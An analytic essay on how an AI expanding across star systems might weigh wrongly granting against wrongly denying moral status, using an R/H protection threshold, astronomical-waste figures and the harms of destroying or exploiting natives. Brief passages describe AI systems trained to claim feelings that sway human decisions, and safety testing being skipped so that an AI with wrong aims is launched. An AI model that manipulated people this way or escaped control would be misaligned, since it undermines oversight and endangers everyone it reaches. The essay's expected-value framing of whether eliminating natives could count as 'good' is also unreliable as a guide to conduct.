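# The costs of wrongly granting and wrongly denying moral status when an AI expands across many star systems

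## The two errors and the rule for weighing them

To attribute moral status to a being is to hold that its interests count for its own sake, and not only because someone else owns it or is fond of it. Philosophers call a being with moral status a moral patient. People make these attributions about each other, about animals and lately about computer systems, and they can make two kinds of error. They can treat a moral patient as a mere thing (under-attribution, or a false negative), or treat a mere thing as a moral patient (over-attribution, or a false positive). Both errors have costs, which are hard to compare even on Earth. The comparison changes when the decisions are made by an artificial intelligence (AI) that expands across many star systems and can turn whatever it finds there into something else.

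Few authors have addressed the question in this form. Ethicists have written separately about animals and machines whose inner lives are uncertain, the value lost when resources in space go unused, suffering on a vast scale, and duties to extraterrestrial life. Comparing the two errors requires combining this work.

### The case

Suppose an AI reaches a distant star system with enough energy and material to support an enormous number of good lives. Something is already there, perhaps a slow chemical network under the ice of a moon, or machinery that an earlier civilisation left running. It responds to its surroundings and keeps itself going, but the AI cannot tell whether it feels anything. The AI can use the system, which would destroy the thing or press it into service, or it can protect the system and move on. It cannot ask for instructions, because a question and its answer would take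 2,000 years to travel across 1,000 light years, and those at home may not know either. In practice the AI could also wait, or use only the empty planets, but the choice between use and protection shows the trade-off most clearly.

The beings whose moral status the AI has to judge could be humans. Sebo (2024), in *The Edge of the Moral Circle*, retells a thought experiment from the end of his own book on the subject. Someone is born into a future where digital minds hold power over biological minds and do not know whether biological minds matter. Should the digital minds assume that humans have no moral significance, full significance, or something in between? Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, asks a similar question about a future superintelligence and lists eight principles it might hold. One is "better safe than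 sorry", which protects beings whose sentience is lower or unknown. Another is that beings of lower sentience get fewer rights and resources. Van Belle rates his confidence in both as high but concedes that no empirical evidence supports any of the eight. In the star-system case these two principles conflict, and a list of principles does not specify how to trade one off against the other.

### What would make the thing a moral patient

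In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo explains moral standing by comparing a person with a painting. Needlessly destroying either can be wrong, but we owe the duty to spare a painting entirely to the people who care about it, while we owe the duty to spare a person directly to that person. Similarly, if the thing on the icy moon is a unique specimen that scientists would love to study, that is a reason to keep it and lowers the net gain from using the site, but it doesn't make the thing a moral patient.

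On the most popular account, a being has moral status if it is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, uses the name sentientism for the view that a being is a moral patient if and only if it is sentient. On this view, consciousness alone is not enough. McClelland uses the philosopher David Chalmers's example of a "Vulcan", a being that has experiences but finds none of them pleasant or unpleasant. According to sentientism, a Vulcan has no interests that anyone could help or harm. McClelland adopts sentientism as a working assumption and acknowledges that it is controversial.

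The rivals to sentientism matter more than usual here, because an AI far from Earth may well meet things that satisfy one account and fail another. Biocentrism, one of eight accounts that Sebo surveys, bases moral standing on life itself, because living things have needs and needs are enough for interests. Van Belle's short review of the ethics of alien life finds positions ranging from protecting every living thing to protecting only the sentient, with a majority at the sentient end. Another rival bases standing on agency. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) build on the political philosophy of John Rawls, for whom persons have two "moral powers": they can understand and act on fair terms of cooperation, and they can form and pursue their own view of what is worth living for. They argue that neither power requires sentience. On this view, a society of machines that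 felt nothing but kept agreements and pursued considered plans could consist of persons with full standing, while a sentientist would grant them no standing.

So the AI has two things to be unsure about: which feature matters, and whether the thing has it. Sebo argues that both kinds of uncertainty should go into the decision. Some made-up numbers show what that does. Suppose the AI is 90% confident that only sentience matters and gives 10% to the view that life is enough. It finds a living mat of cells with a one-in-a-thousand chance of sentience. The probability that the mat is a moral patient is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%, and nearly all of it comes from the view the AI thinks is probably false. (The harm of destroying the mat may also be much smaller if mere life is what counts than if the mat can suffer. A careful AI would therefore work out the expected harm under each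 view separately and add the results.)

### Four outcomes

Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, sets out the possible mistakes in a two-by-two table. His columns give the truth about whether AI systems are sentient, and his rows give what society takes them to be. Carried over to the star system, with the AI's conduct in the rows, the table looks like this:

| | No moral patients in the system | Moral patients in the system |
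|---|---|---|
| **The AI uses the system** | True negative | False negative (under-attribution) |
| **The AI protects the system** | False positive (over-attribution) | True positive |

Changing the rows from belief to conduct changes what they mean, because an agent can protect something while doubting that it is a moral patient, just as people wear seatbelts without expecting to crash.

Caviola names four costs of over-attribution. Society may spend resources on the welfare of things that have none, up to the extreme of a "zombie universe", an advanced civilisation with nobody in it to enjoy it. It may neglect safety, for example by granting freedom to a dangerous system that only pretends to be sentient. It may hold back useful technology, and people may become emotionally attached to things that aren't sentient. The waste of resources applies almost unchanged to the star system. The safety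 cost also applies, though less obviously, because something that can imitate the signs of a mind can get itself left alone, and it may be dangerous. For under-attribution, Caviola lists suffering, possibly across billions or trillions of AI systems, and violations of autonomy, such as altering a sentient being's memories or preferences without its consent.

McClelland thinks that spending resources on insentient machines is bad, but that failing to protect sentient ones is catastrophic. Sebo agrees that treating a subject as an object is worse than treating an object as a subject, but adds that the second error is still bad because actual subjects then lose out. This ranking is hard to dispute when one error is compared with one error, but it does not settle the star-system case, where the errors need not be the same size. Wrongly denying moral status might destroy a handful of dim minds,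 while wrongly granting it might give up a whole star system that could have supported a civilisation.

Caviola also points out that the table presupposes knowledge of the truth, which nobody is likely to have. The AI chooses a row without knowing which column it is in, so it needs an attribution policy, a rule that uses probabilities to decide what to treat as a moral patient.

### From two costs to a threshold

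The rule uses only three quantities. Let R be the value the AI gains by using the site and forgoes by protecting it. Let H, measured in the same unit, be the harm that using the site does if moral patients are there, compared with leaving them alone. Let p be the probability that moral patients are there. The rule takes R and H as given, although estimating them is a large task in itself.

Count protection as zero, whether or not anyone is there. If the AI uses an empty system, the result is R. If it uses an inhabited one, the result is R − H, because the AI still gets the resources, but at the inhabitants' expense. To find the expected value of using the site, weight each result by its probability:

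EV(use) = (1 − p) × R + p × (R − H) = R − pH

The AI collects R for certain and does the harm H with probability p. Protecting is better when this expected value is below zero, so when

pH > R, that is, when p > R/H.

The ratio R/H is the protection threshold. Above it, protecting the site has the higher expected value, and below it using the site does.

Setting the value of protection at zero doesn't affect the choice, even though an inhabited system that the AI leaves alone is surely worth something. If the inhabitants' undisturbed lives have value W, then protecting the system yields W and using it yields W + R − H. The difference is still R − H, and the choice depends only on that difference.

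Textbooks on decisions under uncertainty usually give the threshold in another form, as the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false positive plus the cost of a false negative. The two agree, provided one is careful about what a false negative costs. A false positive here costs R, the resources the AI gave up for nobody's benefit. It is tempting to say that a false negative costs H, but an AI that wrongly uses an inhabited system has also gained R. It ends up at R − H when it could have had 0, so its mistake costs H − R. Then:

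R / (R + (H − R)) = R/H

Mistakenly putting H itself in the denominator would give a threshold of R/(R + H). The error is tiny when H is a thousand times R, but when H is only twice R, the threshold comes out as one third instead of one half.

Suppose R = 1 and H = 1,000, values chosen only for illustration. The threshold is then 0.1%. If the AI puts the chance of moral patients at 0.05%, using the site has an expected value of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it should go ahead. If it puts the chance at 1%, the expected value is 1 − 10 = −9, so it should leave the site alone.

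That second verdict is almost certainly wrong in any single case. Suppose an AI makes 100 separate finds, each with a 1% chance of holding moral patients, and exactly one does. Using all of them gains 100 and does 1,000 in harm, for a total of −900. Following the rule and protecting all of them wastes 99 empty systems but comes out 900 ahead.

### Where the probability comes from

McClelland objects to every rule of this kind. Precautionary rules need a probability threshold, and estimates of machine sentience have such wide margins of error that nobody can say with confidence which side of the threshold a given system falls on. The margins would presumably be even wider for beings with an alien chemistry.

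A partial answer within expected-value reasoning is to average the theories' estimates, weighted by the AI's confidence in each theory. Suppose one theory of consciousness puts the probability for the thing on the moon at 10% and another puts it at 0.01%. An AI that gives each theory half its confidence should use a probability of about 5%, far above the 0.1% threshold in the example. If it gives the generous theory only 1% of its confidence, the average is still 0.11%, just enough to warrant protection. With a threshold this low, the higher estimate tends to determine the decision even when the AI has little confidence in the theory behind it. McClelland's worry then applies to the confidence levels themselves, because someone has to choose them, and choosing 0.5% rather than 1% for the generous theory would reverse the decision.

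McClelland's own solution is sometimes more useful to the AI. A sentient being must be conscious and have valenced states, which are states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. Science can make progress on valence without solving consciousness. McClelland compares this to colour vision in sharks, which lack the cone cells needed to tell colours apart. We can conclude that sharks do not experience colour without knowing whether they are conscious. In the rule, p is the probability of consciousness multiplied by the probability of valenced states given consciousness. Suppose the AI can only narrow the first probability to between 5% and 50%, but finds good evidence that the thing has nothing like valence and puts the second at 0.1%. Then p is between 0.005% and 0.05%. That whole range is below the threshold, so the AI can use the site despite its uncertainty about consciousness.

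The valence test can only rule out moral status, and only if moral status depends on sentience. On Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's view, an unfeeling machine society that met their conditions for personhood would have full moral standing even though it failed the test.

### Protecting what is probably not a mind

Because the threshold is low, the AI in the example should leave alone a thing that it is 99% sure is not a moral patient. People treat other small chances of disaster the same way. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes a similar argument about Emma, a fictional emulation of a human brain used in a company's alignment process. It argues that even on a very conservative 1% probability that emulations have moral interests, the expected harm is enormous. It adds that even people who don't let expected value settle every decision can think that imposing such a risk requires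 a justification. Requiring a justification is weaker than a ban. In the star-system case, R is an obvious candidate for the justification, and the rule tests whether R is large enough.

A figure of one in a thousand also turns up in the literature, and it is easy to confuse with the threshold in the example. Sebo holds that a being with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering should get at least some moral consideration, and *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) reports about the same figure from earlier work by Sebo and Robert Long for cases where the potential harms are severe. The match with the 0.1% above is a coincidence. Sebo's figure is a bar for entering the deliberation at all, and a being that clears it can still lose. The protection threshold is the point at which the being wins, and it moves with the stakes. If H is only 100 times R, the threshold is 1%. A thing with a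 0.5% chance of mattering then clears Sebo's bar comfortably, and the AI should use the site all the same. If H is a million times R, the rule calls for protecting a thing with a one-in-100,000 chance, which falls well short of the bar. (Sebo leaves open whether chances as small as one in a million merit any consideration.)

### When the gain exceeds the harm

R/H can exceed 1. If R is 2,000 and H is 1,000, the threshold is 2, which no probability can reach. The AI should then use the system even if it is certain that moral patients live there. By this accounting, a false negative is no longer an error, because its cost, H − R, is negative.

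Many people will take this as a sign of a mistake, which could be in H or in the form of the rule. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object to reducing what people owe one another to promoting good feelings and preventing bad ones. If they are right, an H that counts only suffering and lost happiness omits part of the wrong done to a person, and a fuller H might be large enough to bring the threshold back below 1. The form of the rule is a problem for someone who holds that taking inhabited systems from their inhabitants is forbidden however much good it would do. No value of H expresses that prohibition, because for any finite H there is a larger R. The rule could still help the AI choose between permissible options, but it would no longer be the AI's whole policy. Ethical views divide sharply over whether there is such a prohibition, and over whether caution is right even when R is small.

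### Caution and expected value

Sebo (2018), in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, distinguishes three principles for treating beings of uncertain sentience. The incautionary principle permits treating them as non-sentient, which sets p at 0 and lets the AI use everything. The precautionary principle requires treating them as sentient, which sets p at 1, so the AI protects every doubtful site where H is greater than R. The expected-value principle multiplies the probability of sentience by the moral value the being would have if it were sentient, which gives pH and leads to the R/H rule. Sebo judges the precautionary and expected-value principles more plausible than the incautionary one. How far these two differ depends on the stakes. With R = 1 and H = 1,000, they differ only for things with less than a 0.1% chance of being moral patients. With R = 900 and H = 1,000, they differ for everything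 with less than a 90% chance. If R exceeds H, neither principle protects anything, because even a being treated as sentient may sometimes be harmed.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng denies that there is a real conflict here. He holds in *Justifying the precautionary principle with expected net-welfare maxim* that expected net welfare best justifies precaution, and that precaution should come in degrees. If a measure costs little or nothing, one should adopt it even for species with only a small likelihood of sentience. That is the R/H rule with R close to zero. Such advice about animals may not transfer to the star system, because leaving an entire system unused may not be cheap. McClelland notes that the precautionary principle, as its defenders apply it to AI, mandates only relatively cheap measures.

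The philosopher Jonathan Birch (Oxford University Press, 2024) says that precautions should be proportionate to the risks, but that proportionality does not reduce to weighing costs against benefits, because deep conflicts of value prevent us from measuring both in one uncontroversial unit. This challenges the rule, which cannot be applied until R and H are in the same unit. As Sebo describes it, Birch's alternative is to have assemblies of randomly chosen citizens ask whether a proposed precaution is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent with other policies. An AI 1,000 light years from home would have no citizens to convene. Its makers could hold an assembly before it leaves, but they would be deliberating about beings that nobody has met, and the AI would still need some way to apply their conclusions to a find they had not foreseen.

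## The cost of protecting what is not a moral patient

Applying the rule requires a value for R, the good that the AI gives up by protecting a site. R depends mostly on how much life a star could support. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated this in 2003 to work out how much is lost by delaying space settlement. Stars burn whether or not anybody uses their light, so each year of delay wastes energy that could have supported good lives. This loss is called astronomical waste.

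### From a supercluster to a single star

Bostrom counts the stars, estimates how much computing each could power, and divides by the computing that one human mind needs. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to contain about 10¹³ stars. With advanced nanotechnology, one star and a planet-sized computer could perform about 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ or fewer. That gives

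10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds running at once.

If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives. A century has roughly 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. He mentions a much higher estimate, 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but sets it aside because it relies on energy that no known technology could capture.

The AI needs the figure for one star, so it drops the factor of 10¹³ for the number of stars in the supercluster. That leaves 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ human-equivalent minds, which are digital minds that each need about as much computation as a human brain. For readers who doubt that digital minds are possible, Bostrom gives a biological alternative of about 10¹⁰ people around an average star. At that density the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean more than 10¹³ fewer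 lives.

R for one star could be 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, depending largely on whether digital minds count. Suppose the AI gives only a 10% chance that digital minds can be moral patients. R then falls tenfold, to 10²⁴, and so does the threshold R/H. If the AI has found a living creature, protection becomes easier to justify. But if it has found a machine, the probability p that the machine is a moral patient also falls tenfold, and the two changes cancel. An AI can't consistently dismiss an alien computer because it is digital and then justify taking the star by the value of its own digital minds.

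### Later estimates

Energy use suggests that 10²⁵ is a plausible figure. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives the Sun's output as 4 × 10²⁶ watts, or 40 watts for each of Bostrom's minds. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, puts the human brain at about 20 watts. Bostrom's figure therefore amounts to capturing all of a Sun-like star's light and running each mind on about twice the power of a human brain. Newberry assumes that only 1% of the light is available for digital minds and gets about 10²³ of them.

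For biological people the revision goes the other way, and it is much larger. The Sun gives out about two billion times the energy that reaches Earth. Newberry multiplies that by 11 billion people, a conservative figure for what Earth can sustain, and gets 2 × 10¹⁹ people around the Sun. That is two billion times Bostrom's 10¹⁰. (Newberry describes the totals that Bostrom published in 2014 as intended to be extremely conservative, since they give a whole star system fewer people than almost anyone thinks Earth alone could support.)

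The estimate of the brain's operations per second is also uncertain. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses about 10¹⁵ in an essay on the stakes of AI moral status. Replacing 10¹⁷ with his figure would raise the number of minds per star to 10²⁷, if the hardware could run each mind on less than half a watt. A reasonable range for digital minds is then 10²³ to 10²⁷ per star, with 10²⁵ in the middle.

Estimates of how many stars are within reach have changed far more than estimates of how many digital minds each star could support. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that about six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to begin colonising the entire reachable universe. Each of their probes carries a replicator of about 30 grams, which builds what it needs from local material on arrival. The probe's speed depends on how it brakes, and they consider 50% of the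 speed of light for nuclear fission, 80% for fusion and 99% for antimatter.

Ord uses the term "affectable universe" for the region that a light signal sent from Earth today could eventually reach. It contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, at least a hundred million times as many stars as Bostrom counted. Slower probes reach less, because the reachable volume grows with the cube of the probe's speed. The AI could reach an eighth of this matter at half the speed of light, about half at 80%, and nearly all of it at 99%.

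None of this raises R for a particular star, but it does mean that R can usually leave out the systems beyond that star. If the AI needed one system as a base for reaching everything beyond it, protecting that system might mean giving up far more than one star. Because launches take so few resources, the AI can usually set out from somewhere else.

R might still be too low. Ord notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas dropping matter into a black hole converts 5.7% of its mass to energy. That would multiply the available energy more than fiftyfold. Computation also takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is getting colder, so a civilisation that waits might do vastly more of it with the same energy. Ord treats this gain only as an upper bound, since hardware may not work reliably at such low temperatures.

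### A star, a planet or a delay

All these figures assume that protecting the find means giving up the whole star. Often it wouldn't, because the thing might live on one planet and the AI might be able to use everything else.

An Earth-like planet catches very little light. From the star, it looks like a small disc of radius r at a distance d, while the light spreads over a sphere of radius d. The planet's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

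πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

Earth has a radius of 6,371 km and is about 150 million km from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. If the Sun's whole output could support 10²⁵ minds, Earth's share could support about 4.5 × 10¹⁵. That is more than half a million times the present human population, but about one two-billionth of the number the whole star could support.

The table converts these numbers into century-long lives over the Sun's remaining five billion years. It also shows the loss from leaving the star unused for a thousand years before using it.

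| What the AI gives up | Lives forgone | Share of the star's value |
|---|---|---|
| The whole star, for good | 5 × 10³² | All of it |
| One planet's share of the light, for good | 2 × 10²³ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The whole star, for 1,000 years | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

Protecting the planet for five billion years means giving up about as much light as leaving the whole star idle for two years and three months. Suppose, for illustration, that the harm H of destroying the inhabitants equals the loss of 10²⁸ lives. If the AI has to give up the whole star, the threshold R/H is 50,000, and no probability justifies protection. If it has to give up only the planet's light, R/H is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and a one in 10,000 chance that the inhabitants are moral patients is more than enough.

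One catch is that Bostrom's 10⁴² operations per second require a planet-sized computer, and the AI needs material to build it. In a system with several planets, the AI can take apart another one, but if the candidate planet is the only large solid body there, protecting it may mean giving up most of the computation the star could power.

An AI could also ruin the planet without touching it. A closed shell of collectors inside the planet's orbit would absorb the starlight and give off the same energy as infrared. The planet would stay roughly as warm, but it would be dark, and anything that lives on light would die. The AI could avoid this by keeping a permanent gap in the shell along the plane of the planet's orbit. For a shell halfway between a Sun-like star and an Earth-like planet, the gap would have to be about 700,000 km high to keep the whole star always visible from the planet, and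 it would let through about half a percent of the star's light. If the AI never caught that light, R would be about 5 × 10²², ten million times the value for the planet's own share of the light.

Collectors beyond the planet's orbit could catch most of the star's light, but they would heat the planet. A closed shell has to get rid of as much energy as the star produces, and if both its faces are equally warm, it radiates inwards as well as outwards. At five times the planet's distance from the star, the shell would add about 54 watts per square metre to the roughly 240 that an Earth-like planet absorbs, warming it by about 13°C before any feedbacks. At ten times the distance, the warming would fall to between 3 and 4°C, but the shell would need four times the area.

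Life under the ice of a moon might not be affected by either change if a giant planet's tides keep it warm, but it would lose that heat if the AI took the giant planet apart for material. So 4.5 × 10¹⁵ is the least the AI could give up by protecting a planet, and the true figure depends on what the inhabitants need from the rest of the system.

### Ten million years of delay

Bostrom claims that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Existential risk is the risk of an outcome that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limits what it can achieve. Hurrying might increase this risk, so he does not conclude from his figures that humanity should hurry.

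If a settled galaxy produces value at a steady rate for T years, a delay of t years loses the fraction t/T of the total. Cutting the risk of losing everything by one percentage point saves 1% of the total in expectation. The two are equal when t is 1% of T, which is 10 million years if T is 1 billion years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the break-even delay is more than 10 million years.

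Ord measures a different loss and reaches a similar result. The expansion of space carries galaxies out of reach, so the affectable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, or 1% in 50 million years. The yearly loss is about three galaxies, but Ord thinks the proportion is what matters for most purposes. He points out that a year's delay would make up for the loss if it improved what a civilisation achieves in each galaxy by one part in five billion.

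The same arithmetic works for one star. If the Sun has five billion years left, leaving it unused for 50 million years loses 1% of its value, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of wrongly losing all of that value by one percentage point. Wrongly granting moral status is therefore less serious than it looks in the first row of the table, because the AI can often correct the mistake. If the AI protects an icy moon, studies it for 1,000 years and finds nobody there, it has lost one five-millionth of the star's value. It loses all 5 × 10³² lives only if it never discovers the mistake or can't return. The AI can't undo the mistaken destruction of a mind, which is one reason to treat delay as a strategy in its own right.

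If the AI can eventually use the star's mass as well as its light, the light that escapes while it waits would be a tiny share of the usable energy, even smaller than if it could use only the light.

### Giving resources and power to things without minds

An AI can also waste a star by using it to support things that are not moral patients. Carlsmith imagines a mistake about AI consciousness leading to a future full of AI citizens who are not conscious. He compares over-attribution to saving two teddy bears from a fire instead of one child, or to leaving smallpox uncured in case the laboratory pipettes are moral patients. Because caring for one thing usually means caring less for another, he thinks some trade-offs have no "safe" side to err on, and the exact probabilities matter. He adds that panpsychists, who believe everything is conscious, still have to choose between the bears and the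 child.

*The importance of getting digital consciousness right*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how people could come to treat AI systems as conscious when they aren't. Companies sell artificial friends and pets that behave as if they were conscious. Experts can't agree on whether they are, so the public goes by behaviour, and law and business follow. The systems, trained to insist that they have feelings, begin to influence decisions about what to build next. By then it is hard to tell people that their digital friends and relatives have no moral status. If systems that only seem conscious are easier to build than conscious ones, most of the future population could be "zombies", the post's word for systems that act like people but experience nothing. The post calls this a cousin of existential risk, perhaps as important to avoid as extinction.

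An AI that fills a star system with zombies forgoes 10²⁵ human-equivalent minds, as many as if it had abandoned the star. Zombies are worse in two ways. Someone may notice that an abandoned star is unused and reconsider, but a star full of zombies looks like a success. Zombies with legal rights, property and votes might also resist anyone who later tried to use the star. The AI can usually undo the mistake of protecting an empty moon, but it may not be able to take back power it has given to mindless machines.

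An AI's power can also spread the harm far beyond one star. In *Dangers on both sides*, the philosopher Robert Long argues that AI offers no obvious cautious option, unlike chickens, which we can treat well with few downsides even if they turn out not to be moral patients. Researchers try to make AI systems safe by deleting those that act dangerously, retraining them and searching for their weaknesses, and much of this might be grossly immoral if the systems were moral patients. But if people wrongly believed the systems were moral patients, they might hinder work that keeps dangerous ones under control. Long considers this the largest near-term risk of wrongly attributing moral status to AI.

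In the star-system case, this harm would arise before the AI leaves home. Suppose its makers skip some tests because they wrongly think the tests would hurt it, and so launch an AI with the wrong aims. This would endanger every star system it could reach, rather than only the 10²⁵ minds around one star. By Bostrom's arithmetic, if the mistake raised existential risk by one percentage point, the loss would be as great as that from a delay of more than 10 million years everywhere.

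In the comments below the forum post, one commenter and the post's author disagree about whether over-attribution is a greater worry than under-attribution. The commenter thinks that treating zombies as conscious would be tragic, but much less so than causing astronomical suffering in digital agents that nobody recognises as moral patients. (The commenter swaps the usual labels and calls the unrecognised suffering a "false positive".) The author replies that over-attribution is the greater worry because unrecognised suffering is much less likely. On this view, suffering is a specialised state that natural selection produced for creatures with our limitations, and engineers are unlikely to produce it by accident. The author is still wary of ranking the two dangers with any confidence.

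The commenter and the author are partly addressing different questions, since the commenter compares how bad the mistakes would be and the author compares how likely they are. An expected cost depends on both. The author's argument is also about machines that people build. If natural selection produces suffering, an alien animal that evolved is a better candidate for it than a chatbot, so the argument gives the AI a reason to take the find on the moon more seriously.

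### Would the AI use the star well?

Bostrom assumes that the lives would be worth living. He considers this a weak assumption because a civilisation capable of settling a supercluster could surely provide at least minimally good conditions. That is plausible, but the civilisation might not choose to do so. Ord warns that over billions of years a civilisation's values might drift so far that something very different replaces its original aims, and he finds it unclear whether this would generally be for better or worse. Jay Olson, in *Capturing the cosmos*, expects that the driving force behind expansion is likely to be a religious cult, not science.

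If the AI might use the star badly, R has to include that. Let q be the probability that it uses the star well, G the value if it does, and B the harm if it doesn't. Then

R = qG − (1 − q)B

The risk that the AI will simply waste the system, where B is zero, lowers R only a little, because a 90% chance of good use still leaves 90% of the value. The risk of suffering can lower it much more. If the AI has a 10% chance of creating a future nine times as bad as the good one is good, then R is 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. Using the system would then gain nothing on average, so even the slightest chance of moral patients would justify leaving it alone. R is also smaller for an AI that often mistakes zombies for minds, because it might fill the system with zombies. R also depends on counting the lives the AI would create as valuable, which some ethical views reject.

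### Would someone else use it?

If another civilisation would use whatever the AI leaves behind, protecting a site gives up less than it seems to. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), the introduction to a series of forum posts, divides the issue into two questions: whether others would claim most of the resources anyway, and whether they would create about as much value with them as humanity would.

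*Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, a later post in the series, estimates the answer to the first question. Its best estimate, from simulations Cook published in 2022, is that other civilisations would take 84% of what humanity would have used. Its conservative estimate of 64% comes from a 2019 model by Finnveden in which a civilisation like ours gets about 5% of its reachable universe, and 36% of that share would go unused if the civilisation had never existed.

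Both figures depend on decision theory, because it affects which possible universes an agent should care about most. On causal decision theory, an agent counts only what its own choice brings about, so its choice matters most in universes where it is alone and its descendants can take the most resources. On evidential decision theory, it also counts what its choice indicates about the choices of others, in this case exact copies of itself elsewhere in a vast universe. Moderately crowded universes contain more copies, so they get more weight. The post finds that on purely causal reasoning the claim that others would take most of the resources is "mostly incorrect". It adds that resources might decay before others arrive, which would lower the estimates.

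People who have thought about whether aliens would settle the same systems disagree considerably. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who thinks one could reasonably put the probability at 90%. It also quotes Ord's reply that we are more likely to be alone in the affectable universe.

Taken at face value, and assuming that others would use the resources equally well, the 84% estimate would cut R to about a sixth of its value, and the 64% estimate to about a third. Either reduction is small compared with the uncertainty about digital minds. The estimates also may not apply to a single star, because they are about humanity never expanding at all. An AI that protects one system deep inside its own territory has probably blocked others from reaching it. Others are more likely to take a star near the border.

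Even there, the threshold might not move. Suppose others would take an abandoned system with probability s, use it as well as the AI would, and do the same harm to anyone living there. Leaving it alone then has an expected value of s(R − pH), while using it has R − pH. The difference is

(1 − s)(R − pH)

which has the same sign as before for any s below 1. The AI has less to gain by using the system, but it also prevents less harm by leaving it. The threshold falls only if the others would be gentler with the inhabitants than the AI would be. If they would be harsher, the AI might do more good by guarding the system than by moving on.

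### Is twice as much twice as good?

Multiplying 10²⁵ minds by the value of one life assumes that value grows in proportion to resources. Bostrom defends a version of this. His conclusion requires that a person's welfare count no less when many other people are also happy, and that lives not be discounted for coming later, though he thinks it would still hold with a moderate discount. If diversity is part of what matters, and extra people add less and less of it, the conclusion can still hold as long as some significant part of what is good keeps growing with the number of people.

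That last condition matters a lot to an AI that already has many stars. If all value grew with the logarithm of the number of stars in use, the star after the first 10²² would add about 10²² times less than the second did, and almost any chance of moral patients there would justify protecting it. But if just 1% of value grows in proportion to resources, R is still at least 10²³ minds. An AI that gives some credence to both views, and counts the first star as worth the same on each, should therefore use nearly the proportional figure unless it is very sure that extra lives stop mattering.

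## The cost of destroying or exploiting moral patients

The harm H has two parts. If the AI destroys the beings it finds, they lose the rest of their lives and their descendants never live. If it exploits them, it harms them for as long as they are useful. An AI can do both to one population, for instance by scanning a few individuals, taking their planet apart for material and then running copies of them. The two parts need separate estimates because the size of the native population greatly affects the harm from destruction but hardly affects the harm from exploitation.

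### Destruction

Suppose a planet has ten billion natives whose lives are about as rich and as long as human ones, and their population would stay constant for the star's remaining five billion years. The table compares what they lose with what the AI gains. As before, the whole star is worth 5 × 10³² digital lives to the AI, and the light that reaches the planet is worth 2 × 10²³.

| What the AI counts as lost | H, in century-long lives | R/H if protection costs the whole star | R/H if protection costs only the planet's light |
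|---|---|---|---|
| The natives alive now | 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Also their descendants on the planet | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁵ | 400,000 |
| Also a 10% chance that they would fill their own star | 5 × 10³¹ | 10 | Does not apply |
| Also a 10% chance that they would fill 1,000 stars that otherwise stay empty | 5 × 10³⁴ | 0.01 | Does not apply |

In the first two rows, no probability that the natives are moral patients would justify protecting them, even if the AI could use everything around the star except the planet. The sunlight that falls on the planet alone could support 400,000 times as many digital lives as the natives and all their descendants would ever live there. Protection would be justified only if each native life lost counted as much as 400,000 digital lives that never begin.

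The same thing happens whenever the natives turn energy into good lives less efficiently than the AI would. If the AI only adds up lives, the natives are replaceable, and better hardware will always support a larger population in their place. Anyone who thinks that killing somebody is much worse than failing to create somebody will reject this way of counting.

The natives might not stay on their planet, though. If they have a probability e of one day using their own star as well as the AI would, that adds e × R to H, and the threshold becomes roughly 1/e. With e at 10% it is 10. It can't fall below 1, because the best the natives could do with the star is what the AI is about to do with it. (The last column has no figure here because an AI that spares the planet and takes the rest of the star has already closed off this future.)

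H grows much faster if the natives would go on to other stars. A 10% chance of filling 1,000 stars is worth 100 stars, which lowers the threshold to 1% if those stars would otherwise stay empty. If the AI would otherwise settle them and would use them equally well, the natives' expansion adds nothing to H beyond their home star. If the natives would get 10% more value out of each star than the AI, the same 10% chance makes H about ten times R, for a threshold of about 10%. If they would get 10% less, H is about minus ten times R, and by this calculation the AI does good by wiping them out. Colonisers on Earth often claimed that they would make better use of the land than the people living on it. An AI that reaches the same conclusion should question its estimate before acting on it.

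H could also be negative because the natives' lives are bad. The philosopher David Pearce has imagined "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve the suffering of alien wildlife. If most of the creatures in an ecosystem die painfully soon after birth, an AI that counts only welfare might see the end of that ecosystem as a benefit. To judge that, it would have to know a lot about how the creatures feel, and here it isn't sure that they feel anything.

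### Exploitation

Once the AI has a working copy of an alien mind, the number of copies it can run depends on its hardware. A star that can support 10²⁵ human-equivalent minds could run 10¹⁵ copies, or 100,000 times the native population in the example, on one ten-billionth of its computing power.

Brian Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2011) argues that a civilisation that harnessed more of a star's energy than planet-bound life does could run orders of magnitude more minds. Tomasik therefore expects that space settlement would increase suffering even if every planet within reach held suffering wildlife and the settlers were committed to helping it. He puts the chance that settlement by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%. That estimate leaves out happiness, so it is not the chance that settlement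 would be bad overall.

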